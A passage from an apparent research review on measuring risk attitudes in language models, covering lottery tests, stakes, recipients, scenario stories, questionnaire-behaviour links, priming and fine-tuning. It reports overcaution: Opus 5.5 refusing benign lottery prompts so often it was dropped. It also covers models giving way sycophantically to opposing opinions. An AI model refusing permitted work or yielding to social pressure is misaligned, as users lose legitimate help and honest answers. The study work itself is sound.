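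Mikaelson and colleagues tested four current models on all of these changes except the one to reasoning, which cannot be switched off in some of the models. For repeats of the same prompt, they report the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent. For each kind of change, they report the largest difference between versions, leaving out the most variable fifth of the structural and semantic variants. The table gives all these spreads in tokens, and a lower figure means a more stable model.

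| What changed | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeats of one prompt) | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 0.312 |
| Structural variants | 0 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.860 |
| Semantic variants | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.907 |
| Order of the options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Amounts shown together or singly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Response format | 0.185 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.431 |

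Opus 5 is by far the least stable of the four models. Its certainty equivalent moved by almost 1.5 tokens, or 15% of the lottery's expected value, depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or separately. One sentence in the paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable, but the figures show the opposite.

Some of the rewordings change more than the wording. One semantic variant tells the model that its tokens convert to compute credits, and two structural variants add that its goal is to maximise tokens. A model with a settled risk preference could reasonably choose differently in response to either addition. Mikaelson and colleagues treat computing resources as a substantive change in a later experiment. Part of Opus 5's spread may therefore be reasonable, but this doesn't justify its response to the order of the options.

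### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

To see how stability changed over time, Mikaelson and colleagues ran the ladder on fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, with up to three sizes per generation. They varied only format, order, presentation and reasoning. The full-size models' answers became more stable from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6. Their average certainty equivalent also rose, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1's figure corresponds to an r of about 0.29, just below the 0.3 to 0.5 that Holt and Laury estimated for people.

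The smaller models approached risk neutrality less directly. The "mini" series rose from 7.23 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 at GPT-4.1, and the "nano" series fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, every size was within half a token of risk neutrality.

Independent data support the same conclusion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports that when the gamble had a lower expected value than the sure option, GPT-4o mini chose the gamble in 54% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 6% and GPT-5.2 in 3%. Some of those gambles could lose money, so the pattern is not limited to gambles that offer only gains.

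Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value and act on it. The result of that calculation doesn't depend on the prompt's tone, so the models would become risk neutral and stable at the same time. There is some support for this in the older OpenAI models, which came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts at once and when they wrote out their reasoning. Both conditions make it easier to calculate and compare.

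However, models can also be stable when they don't follow expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues also reworded stories in which models had been cautious. In some, a low result triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or the authorities seizing a bank. The models' switching points in these stories were well away from the expected value, but rewording moved them by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from the gamble's worst payoff (0) to its best (1). Where a low result was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, rewording moved the switching points by 0.15 to 0.24. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the prompt makes it clear which rule applies, whether that rule is to maximise the expected value or never to cross a threshold.

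### Larger sums

If newer models simply maximised expected value, the size of the payoffs would not matter. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this with coin tosses that pay half or one and a half times their expected value. They raised the expected value from $10 to $10 million and offered 41 sure amounts at each level. The table gives approximate risk premiums as a share of expected value, with positive figures for risk aversion. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)

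| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Sure amount worth as much as the $10 million toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |

Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The other four models became more cautious as the sums grew, which CRRA does not allow. To fit Sonnet 5's choices, r would have to rise from about 0.75 at $10 to 1.9 at $10 million.

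The prompt stated the expected value of every toss, so the caution cannot come from failing to calculate it. GPT-5.6's answers on the token ladder were almost perfectly stable and risk-neutral, but it still gave up about $800,000 of expected value at the top of the range. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore accept that the ladder alone can't show that a model maximises expected value in general.

They suggest that the models may be imitating people, or that training may have taught them to be more careful when more is at stake. The models behaved more like Holt and Laury's participants did with real money, although all the models' payoffs were hypothetical and most were far larger than the few hundred dollars in that experiment. Alternatively, the models may treat the fifteenth million as less useful than the first.

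Llama's steadiness also depends on how the experimenter asks. In a separate series of bare coin tosses, with expected values from $4 to $200, Llama became more cautious as the sums rose. It valued an even chance of $400 at only about $123. The prompt for the larger sums stated the expected value and asked for written reasons, which may have led Llama to calculate. GLM-5.2 was even more cautious, valuing the same toss at about $65. It valued the 20-token lottery at 9.5 tokens when choosing for itself, so a risk profile based on the token ladder would not have shown this caution.

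### Whose tokens they are

The next experiment used the 20-token lottery again, with each model instructed to choose for itself, another AI or a person. When choosing for others, it had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents in tokens.

| Model | For itself | For another AI | For a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
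| Qwen3 8B | 9.50 | 9.58 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.50 | 9.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.86 | 9.58 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 9.58 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 9.48 | 7.98 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 9.18 | 7.76 |

Five models took different amounts of risk depending on the recipient, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. Opus 5 took less risk with its own tokens than with another AI's, while Llama and Kimi took more.

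The four models whose choices didn't depend on the recipient were the most consistent, but they arguably did the task worse. Holt and Laury's estimates for people imply 5 to 7.4 tokens, and Kimi's 7.76 and Opus 5's 7.98 are much closer to that range than GPT-5.6's 9.50. An assistant that gambles with a client's money as if the client were risk neutral takes more risk than most clients would want.

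### What the tokens buy

Mikaelson and colleagues then specified what the recipient would get from the tokens. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant either more computing power or stronger steering, which the prompt described as pushing the AI's future responses towards helpful and aligned behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. The table shows the change in certainty equivalent from the same recipient's earlier score. A negative figure means more caution, and a dash means no reliable shift.

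| Model | Own computing | Own steering | Other AI's computing | Other AI's steering | Person's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | −0.22 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | invalid | invalid | invalid | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | −0.45 | +0.14 | −0.26 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | – | – | −0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | −0.32 | – | – | – |
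| GLM-5.2 | – | – | −0.27 | −0.24 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.51 | −1.06 | −0.89 | −1.18 | – |
| Kimi K3 | −0.29 | −0.73 | – | −0.59 | +0.39 |

Of the 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that both shifts towards the gamble were smaller than one rung of the ladder. So were 16 of the 18 shifts towards caution; the exceptions were Opus 5's two responses to steering. In all six comparisons where steering and computing had reliably different effects, steering produced more caution.

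Even the larger shifts are hard to interpret as risk aversion. The prompts gave no exchange rate between tokens and computing power or steering, so taking a sure ten tokens would be reasonable on the assumption that the first ten buy most of what is useful. Money had an exchange rate, but only people could receive it, so the experiment cannot compare the effect of money with that of computing power.

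### Pensions, crops and oversight

The most realistic test replaced tokens with 13 short stories. Six put the model in charge of a human matter, such as choosing a crop for a region in drought. The other seven concern an AI system's own situation, such as its energy supply or number of users. Each story offers a choice between a sure result and a gamble with equal chances of a better or worse result.

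Most models were close to risk neutral in most stories. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of them, giving up more than 20% of the expected value. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk averse only in the story about a pension fund for teachers.

Opus 5's largest shift came in a story about autonomy. The gamble gave the AI an even chance of making 80 or 10 of every 100 decisions without human review, and the alternative was a guaranteed number in between. On a scale from 0 for the worst payoff to 1 for the best, Opus 5's switching point was 0.44 lower in this story than in a plain coin toss with the same structure. It would accept a guaranteed number barely above the gamble's worst outcome, and in one reply it chose a guaranteed 14 decisions over a gamble with an expected value of 45. Its stated reasons were that human oversight catches its errors and that a framework that might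 contain errors is unreliable. GPT-5.6 and Gemini treated autonomy as a quantity to maximise and compared the expected values.

The test scores Opus 5's choice as risk aversion, but the model's stated reasons have more to do with whether an AI should want autonomy at all. A developer might welcome the choice for that reason, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 will be equally careful with somebody's database.

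In the pension story, Opus 5 was offered a sure 5% a year for a decade or an even chance of 12% or 2%. It took the sure return in one reply, where it considered a CRRA coefficient of about 5 appropriate for a pension fund. In another, it took the gamble and claimed that this would be the better choice even at a coefficient of 10, because the gamble would still be worth 5.9% a year. That figure is correct for a single year's growth, but when the same coefficient is applied to wealth after ten years, the gamble is worth only about 2.8% a year, well below the sure 5%. The argument for the gamble therefore rested at least partly on a calculation over the wrong period.

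Mikaelson and colleagues summarise each model's results in a three-part profile: average caution, sensitivity to the setting, and whether the model switches sharply or gradually. They define sensitivity as a change from risk averse to risk seeking, so every model scores zero, even Opus 5, which shifts a lot but always towards caution. A company choosing a model would also need to look at the separate results.

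### Did older models fail to calculate?

The expected-value explanation could mean that newer models are better at calculating expected value, or that they are more willing to base their choices on it. To find out which, Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. Two other AI models then classified the written reasons for 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value, and for a sample of choices of the option with the higher one. The classifying models were not told which model had written each reply.

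Most older models calculated correctly. Outside the GLM family, miscalculation explained at most 5% of the cases where any given model didn't choose the higher expected value. Four of the older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, based their choice on the story instead of the numbers more often than their successors did. Newer models often ignored the story. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

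The readier-to-act version therefore fits better, though more frequent calculation may also have contributed to the trend on the token ladder. That trend comes only from OpenAI models, and the share of replies that stated an expected value rose most in the GPT family, from 54% to 94%. As Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, written reasons are weak evidence about how a model reached its choice. The older models' response to seeing all the amounts at once is better evidence because it does not rely on what they wrote.

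The trend also doesn't hold for every model family. Compared with bare coin tosses of the same shape, the setting changed 65 of 131 usable results for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. The Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families account for the improvement. Their older models changed in 5 to 13 settings each, and their newer ones in at most one. Most of the newer models' 43 changes come from Llama, Kimi and GLM. GLM-5.2 and Llama 4 were also more cautious than their predecessors on bare coin tosses.

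Anthropic's larger models fit the explanation least well. Opus 5 usually calculated the expected value and then decided whether other considerations outweighed it. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the analysis. It refused every time when the tokens were its own, and 69% of the time when they belonged to a person and had no stated use. Opus 5 refused none of 17,750 calls on the same prompts.

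A refusal is not a choice of the safe option, so Opus 5.5's refusals do not by themselves support the paper's introduction, which describes the model as extremely risk averse. In the autonomy story, the refusal rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. A preference about risk would hardly depend on the order of the options. The refusals came from a safety filter that gives no reasons, so they may reflect the filter's response to certain wording more than how the model weighs a gamble.

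### The limits of even odds

The study used even odds, which are the easiest test of expected-value calculation because the answer is halfway between the two payoffs. A model that chooses by expected value in this test may not do so when it faces a 2% chance of disaster. The study also did not separate risk aversion from valuing each additional unit of a payoff less, and none of its experiments let a model act as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues leave it to later work to test whether a model's risk profile predicts whether it will break safety rules or try to cheat on a task.

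Another test of consistency is whether the same models are bolder in every task. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* compared six models on three tasks: steering a drone, assigning urgency to patients and investing money. In each task, the model first rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to aggressive. Comparing actions at the same danger rating separates how a model responds to risk from how dangerous it rates the situation.

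Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking correlated only weakly with the others (0.33, not statistically significant), so the claim of consistency depends heavily on treating Grok 4 as an exception. The models' sensitivity to rising danger also varied by task. The study supports the modest claim that some models are reliably bolder than others, even though each may take more risk in one setting than another.

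### Prices that no formula determines

If answers are stable because the model calculates them, they should be less stable on questions with nothing to calculate. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions of this kind in July 2026. The model reads a short description of a user's priorities and estimates in dollars what flights, apartments and hotel rooms are worth to that person, with no lotteries involved. Software that shops for someone could use such estimates to pick the best offer.

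Ford and colleagues asked for the same information in two ways. One question asks for the most the user would pay for an item. The other shows two items with their prices and asks how much the price of the second would have to change to make the offers equally attractive. If a single utility function U lies behind the answers, and an offer's value is U minus its price, the price change for items x and y at prices p and q must be

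(U(y) − q) − (U(x) − p)

Suppose the model estimates that the user would pay at most $300 for a flight listed at $220, and $400 for one listed at $360. The first flight leaves the user $80 better off and the second $40, so the second would have to cost $40 less to match the first. If the model answers the direct question by raising the second price, the two methods recommend different flights.

Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. For each description, Ford and colleagues then looked for the set of item values that best fitted the model's average answers, assuming nothing about why one item is worth more than another. In all six models, even the best-fitting values missed the answers by more than chance variation could explain. Five of the models failed in this way on all nine descriptions. The remaining error was 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19% to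 45% for hotels. The hotel questions included strange offers, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night, so the larger errors may not reflect ordinary use.

| Model | Comparisons where the two methods disagreed (of 48) | Comparisons where they favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 | 2 |
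| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 | 1 |

The table counts only disagreements too large to attribute to chance. Qwen's count is low, probably because its answers varied so much between repeats that fewer of the differences were statistically clear. Its errors for flights and hotels were the largest of the six models, so the low count does not make it the most consistent.

Models were also inconsistent when a comparison was split into steps. A model can compare a small apartment with a large one directly or through several apartments in between, and the steps should add up to the direct answer. In a small test with four such paths, the gap between the sum of the steps and the direct answer grew for every model as the steps became finer. Going from two steps to 16 raised the gap from about 6% to 12% of the price for GPT-5.5, and from 8% to 36% for GPT-OSS.

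These results fit the view that newer models answer steadily on the token ladder because they apply a formula. The comparison is loose, because Ford and colleagues tested other models and asked what a described user would want instead of what the model itself would choose. People also give different values when the question changes, and the audit included no human participants. Asking the users both kinds of question would show whether the models are less consistent than the people they represent, and which of the two answers, if either, matches what those people want.

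## Questionnaire answers compared with behaviour

A questionnaire would be the simplest way to measure a model's risk-taking, since it needs neither lotteries nor a simulated task, but its score would be useful only if it predicted what the model does. Several research groups have tested this by comparing models' answers about themselves with their behaviour. In people, self-reports and behavioural tasks hardly correlate, so a weak link in models would not be surprising.

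### Personality traits and the card task

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model completed a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. In separate conversations, the models did tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy, which here means giving way to someone else's opinion.

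The risk-taking task was the "cold" version of the Columbia Card Task, in which the model chooses in advance how many of the 32 cards to turn over. Han and colleagues ran everything 27 times per model, varying the temperature and the system prompt (the general instructions at the start of a conversation). They tested whether higher trait scores went with more risk-taking. Based on research on people, they expected a particular direction for every trait except neuroticism.

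| Trait | Expected from research on people | Estimate for all 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | more risk | −0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | less risk | +0.76 |
| Extraversion | more risk | −0.66 |
| Agreeableness | less risk | −0.96 |
| Neuroticism | unclear | −0.79 |
| Self-regulation | less risk | +0.01 |

A positive estimate means more risk-taking. None of the six estimates was statistically significant, and only the one for agreeableness had the expected sign. Han and colleagues also analysed small models, large models, the Llama family and the Qwen family separately. The only association significant at the 5% level was in the Qwen family, where higher self-regulation went with fewer cards, as it does in people.

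Results on the other tasks were similar. Across all models, traits and tasks, about 24% of the associations were significant. Chance alone would make about 5% significant, so the models' answers were probably related to their behaviour in some way. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the same direction as in humans, and chance would give 50%. A developer who learned that a model rates itself as conscientious would therefore not know whether to expect more caution or less. For Qwen3 235B, 82% of the associations ran in the human direction. It was the only model whose result clearly exceeded chance, and with 12 models, one could do so by luck.

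The card task was also a poor test of personality, because the prompt stated the odds and payoffs and told the models to maximise their total points. A model following that instruction should aim for the best number of cards, however open or agreeable it claims to be. The lack of a link between questionnaire answers and card choices may therefore mean only that the models treated the task as arithmetic.

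### Asking about the task itself

Some of the same researchers then considered whether earlier studies had looked for the link under the wrong conditions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik and colleagues point out that broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people. Models had also answered the questionnaires and done the tasks in separate conversations, so nothing carried their stated intentions over into the task. The new experiments varied both conditions in 11 models, the newest of which date from 2025 and include Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

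As an alternative to the Big Five, Kocielnik and colleagues used Icek Ajzen's 1991 theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, the immediate cause of an action is the intention to do it, which depends on the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure she feels and how much control she thinks she has. A questionnaire based on the theory names the exact action and situation. For example, an item for the card task concerns intending to turn cards carefully in this game, whereas a Big Five item might concern being cautious in general.

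Each of these questionnaires had two versions. For the card task, one described a policy of avoiding losses and the other a policy of seeking gains. The model rated statements about the policy from 1 to 7, and the researchers scored its play by how closely it followed that policy. They never told the model to act consistently with its ratings.

They then calculated a correlation for each model across 54 runs and averaged the results over the models. The runs differed in system prompt, temperature, random seed and policy. The correlation is positive if a model's play fits a policy better when the model rates that policy higher. A model that always turns few cards and prefers the loss-averse policy also gets a positive correlation, even if its ratings and play never change.

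The other three tasks covered sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. For sycophancy, the model answered moral dilemmas, then answered them again after reading an opposing opinion. For honesty, it answered factual questions and rated its confidence twice. For implicit bias, it matched words to social groups. The first two columns of figures below give the correlation between ratings and behaviour. The last two show how closely the ratings and the behaviour each matched across the two types of conversation under the same settings.

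| Task | Link in one conversation | Link in separate conversations | Match of ratings | Match of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card task | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.81 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | +0.59 | −0.02 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.52 | +0.98 |

In the card task, the fall in the average correlation from 0.22 to 0.12 was not statistically significant, so the data don't show that separating the conversations weakened the link. The link was already small, since a correlation of 0.22 explains about 5% of the variation in play and one of 0.12 explains between 1% and 2%. Correlations also differed widely between models. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.78 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 0.5 for Qwen3 235B and Mistral Large, while seven of the 11 models had no significant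 link.

The low figure for separate conversations partly reflects noise. Card-task ratings from matched runs correlated at only 0.23, and the numbers of cards at 0.41. If those figures are treated as reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between the two measures would produce a correlation of only about √(0.23 × 0.41), or 0.31. Many of the runs differed only in temperature and random seed, which are more likely to add noise than to change how much risk a model takes.

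The Big Five traits predicted behaviour less well. When the questionnaire and the card task were in the same conversation, the best trait correlated with play at only 0.06. When they were in separate conversations, the best trait for each task correlated at 0.07 or less. In the same-conversation test, three of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait had significant correlations, about as many as chance would produce, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

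These figures describe variation within each model. The one possible Big Five signal between models was that those rating themselves as more neurotic on average also turned fewer cards on average. This result rests on 11 models, and a similar comparison for openness and implicit bias came out opposite to the human pattern, so the neuroticism result needs repeating with more models before anyone relies on it.

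When Kocielnik and colleagues pooled the four tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between intentions and behaviour in separate conversations: Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66). Llama's result is little evidence about risk. Its intentions had no link to its play in the card task even within one conversation (−0.07), and much of its pooled figure probably comes from the honesty task, where its correlation in separate conversations was 0.97.

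### When the questionnaire changes the behaviour

A language model generates each reply from all the earlier text in the conversation. If a questionnaire comes before the task, that text includes the questionnaire's wording and the model's own ratings, which can influence how the model plays. Psychologists call this effect priming. Ratings and play may therefore agree because the same text influenced both, even if the ratings don't reveal any disposition the model had beforehand.

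Kocielnik and colleagues could check for priming because they also had the models do the tasks with no questionnaire in the conversation.

| What came before the task | Cards turned, of 32 | Answers changed to match the opposing opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire | 8.9 | 55% |
| Questionnaire on avoiding losses, or on independent judgement | 8.1 | 0% |
| Questionnaire on seeking gains, or on deferring when uncertain | 18.9 | 43% |
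| Big Five questionnaire | 13.2 | 17% |

Models turned more than twice as many cards after rating the gain-seeking policy as they did with no questionnaire, although nobody had told them to follow the policy. The loss-averse version made little difference, because the models already played cautiously. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which has nothing to do with cards, raised the number by almost half. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering questions about traits makes trait-related ideas more prominent in the text that the model continues. Any long series of questions might also raise the number, which a control with 44 questions on an unrelated topic could test.

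The sycophancy test gives the clearest evidence of priming. Under social pressure, models changed more than half their answers when they had seen no questionnaire, but almost none after rating a policy of independent judgement. An auditor who gave the questionnaire and the test in one conversation would therefore conclude that the models resist social pressure, even though they often give in when a user starts a new conversation.

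The evidence is less clear for the card task. The correlation fell only slightly when the conversations were separate. The card task was also the only one in which play varied smoothly with the ratings among runs that used the same version of the questionnaire. In the other three, each model's runs formed two clusters, one per version, so the correlation mostly reflected the difference between the versions. Priming could still explain the smooth pattern within one conversation, because having just rated a policy 7 is a stronger hint than having rated it 5. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend separate conversations for any questionnaire meant to predict behaviour in deployment, where a model rarely has its earlier answers in context.

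### Personas change the answers

Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 persona prompts, short character descriptions that give a model the same identity in every conversation. The personas made the models' self-reports steadier but did not strengthen their link to behaviour. Between the two types of conversation, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.67 for ratings of intention and from 0.01 to 0.61 for Big Five openness. The link between intentions and card play in separate conversations was 0.10 with personas and 0.12 without. No model that lacked a link across the four tasks gained one, and the links for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 weakened to 0.40 and 0.50.

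Han and colleagues gave models personas aimed at a particular trait, for example by telling them to be disciplined, persistent and goal-oriented. With this persona, scores on the self-regulation questionnaire rose significantly, but the number of cards the models turned did not reliably change.

One likely reason is that the questionnaire items resemble the persona description. A model described in its prompt as disciplined can agree with a statement about discipline by restating the prompt. In the card task, it has to work out how many cards a disciplined player would choose. Such a player might stop early, or might calculate the best number and stick to it. Most of the 30 characters have even less bearing on a card game.

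These experiments therefore show that personas can make self-reports steadier without making them better predictors of behaviour. Personas can still change risky choices, since a short description of a person shifted models' lottery choices considerably in Jia and colleagues' experiments. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, by some of the same researchers, intervenes on a model's internal activations instead of its prompt.

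### Items that reveal what they measure

A model's questionnaire answers can be consistent with one another even if they are a poor guide to its behaviour. A model that agrees with one statement about being forgiving will usually agree with the next statement about kindness, which looks like a stable trait. Song and colleagues found that questionnaire profiles disagreed with the probabilities models assign to replies to everyday queries. They attribute the consistency to the wording of the questionnaire items, which gives away the trait, so a model can recognise it and answer all the items about it in the same way.

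The evidence concerns values and personality, not risk-taking. The researchers first measured how much of the variation in a model's scores depended on the trait or value each item was about. The share was about half for the questionnaires, but for the reply probabilities it was no higher than if the replies had been grouped at random. When people rated the same replies for similarity to their own thinking, they gave similar ratings to replies that expressed the same value, so the low figure for the models was not due to the replies themselves.

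Next, Song and colleagues asked models whether each item measured a given trait or value. They scored the answers on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The models averaged 0.69 to 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the replies.

Models may recognise what an item measures without using that knowledge, so Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of two questionnaires to hide what they measured. The item "is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation that the trait explained fell from 49% to 24%. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53% to 43%, which was not statistically significant. Answers to the rewritten items also agreed somewhat better with the reply probabilities.

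Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, seems to contribute. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. The share of variation that the target value explained rose from 42% to 61% on the original values questionnaire but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten one. The training may have taught the models to give approved answers when they can identify the value at issue.

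People can also tell that an item about forgiving others measures agreeableness, yet their answers still predicted which replies they identified with. Transparency is therefore a problem mainly when respondents have little else to base their answers on. Risk questionnaires are probably just as transparent. A model can easily tell that a DOSPERT item about bungee jumping concerns risk, and its training may favour the responsible-sounding answer. Repeating the rewriting experiment with DOSPERT would show how much this matters.

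Kocielnik and colleagues' items for the card task are even more transparent, since they state the policy. This may be part of why they appeared to work within one conversation. But an item can be specific without being transparent, like the rewritten item about talking. For example, a researcher could ask an agent that manages servers what it would do before changing a database, without mentioning caution. Neither group tested such items on risk-taking.

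### Whether the model may answer "it depends"

Part of the gap between what models claim and what they choose comes from how researchers ask. The best evidence concerns values such as truthfulness and privacy, not willingness to take risks. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) ranked 16 values for each model in two ways. For the stated ranking, the model had to choose between two values at a time, in the abstract. For the revealed ranking, it had to choose between two actions in each of a large set of dilemmas, and the researchers worked out which values its choices favoured. The dilemmas are called AIRiskDilemmas because they involve dangers from AI, and they contain no lotteries.

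Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the comparison with 24 models and added two answer options, "equal preference" and "depends". In the abstract comparisons, every model used these neutral answers at least 48% of the time, and some used almost nothing else. Forced choices had hidden this indifference, because a model with no preference between two values still has to name one, and its answer counts as much as a firm preference.

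When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the abstract comparisons and left them out of the ranking, the two rankings agreed much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. But many models then declined to choose in most dilemmas, which left too few choices to rank 16 values, so the low correlation is weak evidence that the models contradict themselves. Putting a model's own stated ranking into its system prompt did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

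The same problem can arise with risk. In Payne's abstract version of the gamble, GPT-4o and o3 almost always expressed indifference but took the certain option when they had to choose. A study that allowed a neutral answer in the questionnaire but not in the task would record this as a neutral self-report followed by cautious behaviour, though the model might only be breaking a tie. Comparisons of the card task, which has no neutral option, with a seven-point scale should at least report how often models choose the scale's midpoint.

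### How much narrow questionnaires predict

Kocielnik and colleagues do not dismiss self-reports. Within one conversation, and leaving out implicit bias, the link between task-specific ratings and behaviour averaged 0.40, within the range of about 0.25 to 0.50 that they cite for intentions and behaviour in people. The models' ratings were also related to each other as the theory predicts, with attitude the best predictor of intention and social pressure the weakest. Studies that used only broad traits may therefore have missed links that would appear with a better questionnaire.

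Honesty provides the strongest evidence that questionnaire answers reflect behaviour, because the average correlation between them was still 0.53 in separate conversations, where priming cannot explain it. But three models produced most of that average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 all had correlations above 0.85, while seven of the others were at 0.15 or below. The questionnaire can still be useful, but a developer would first have to run the task on a new model to check whether its answers reflect its behaviour.

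Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether rating habits explained the correlation for the card task, since a model that tends to rate everything highly can distort it. They took pairs of runs with the same settings and compared the difference in ratings between the two policies with the difference in cards turned. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46, which makes it unlikely that rating habits created the link. However, these pairs came from the one-conversation experiment, where the two versions of the questionnaire had pushed the number of cards turned in opposite directions.

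The strong negative correlation for implicit bias shows a mismatch between the models' stated intentions and their behaviour, but not that stronger intentions to avoid bias go with more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the correlation to training that changed what models claim more than it changed their associations. But a model that makes the same stereotyped associations in every run will automatically get a negative correlation if it rates the unbiased policy higher, because its behaviour always fits the other policy better. When the researchers compared differences between paired runs, the correlation was slightly positive (0.16).

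Low cost is the main argument for questionnaires, and it matters less for models than for people. Human participants need time and payment for a behavioural task, whereas a model can play the card game for a fraction of a cent, so a developer who wants to know how it plays can simply have it play. Kocielnik and colleagues' primary experiment involved about 103,000 calls to models and cost around $200. Questionnaires would save much more on long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and deals with the results over many steps, but Kocielnik and colleagues did not test such tasks and warn that the link between answers and behaviour may be different there.

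## Training and steering experiments

To test whether a single disposition produces both a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour, researchers can change its risk preference using one measure and check whether the other measures change too. This is a more direct test than a correlation, which can't show whether the measures share a cause. If they do, a model changed to take more risks in lotteries should also take more risks in card games and give more risk-tolerant answers to questionnaires. Researchers have made such changes by training models further and by altering their internal activations as they answer.

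### What ordinary training does to risk preference

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked whether training a model to behave well also changes how much risk it takes. They first had 30 models describe themselves as risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse, then say how much of $10 they would invest in an asset that was equally likely to double the investment or lose it. The models that called themselves risk loving invested more, and this held when the sums were 10 or 50 times as large. Both questions were about risk, so this was an easier test than predicting card play from personality. The asset's expected gain was zero, so under expected utility theory a risk-averse investor would invest nothing and a risk-seeking one would invest everything. Amounts in between may be useful for ranking the models by risk tolerance, but they can't be used to calculate a CRRA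 coefficient.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, by continuing its training on selected examples. They trained some versions on one kind of example (harmless, helpful or honest answers) and another version on all three. The original model's answers mostly described it as risk neutral. The version trained on all three gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time. It also invested less than the original as the sums grew, and it shifted money from a fund of American shares to Treasury notes. Instructing it to be risk loving did not easily reverse this.

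In another test, the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and scored how much the companies would invest. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after training on harmlessness, and to 0.001 after training on all three values. Scores from versions trained on a single value predicted companies' later spending better than the original model's scores. On its own, the score from the version trained on all three was not significantly related to later spending.

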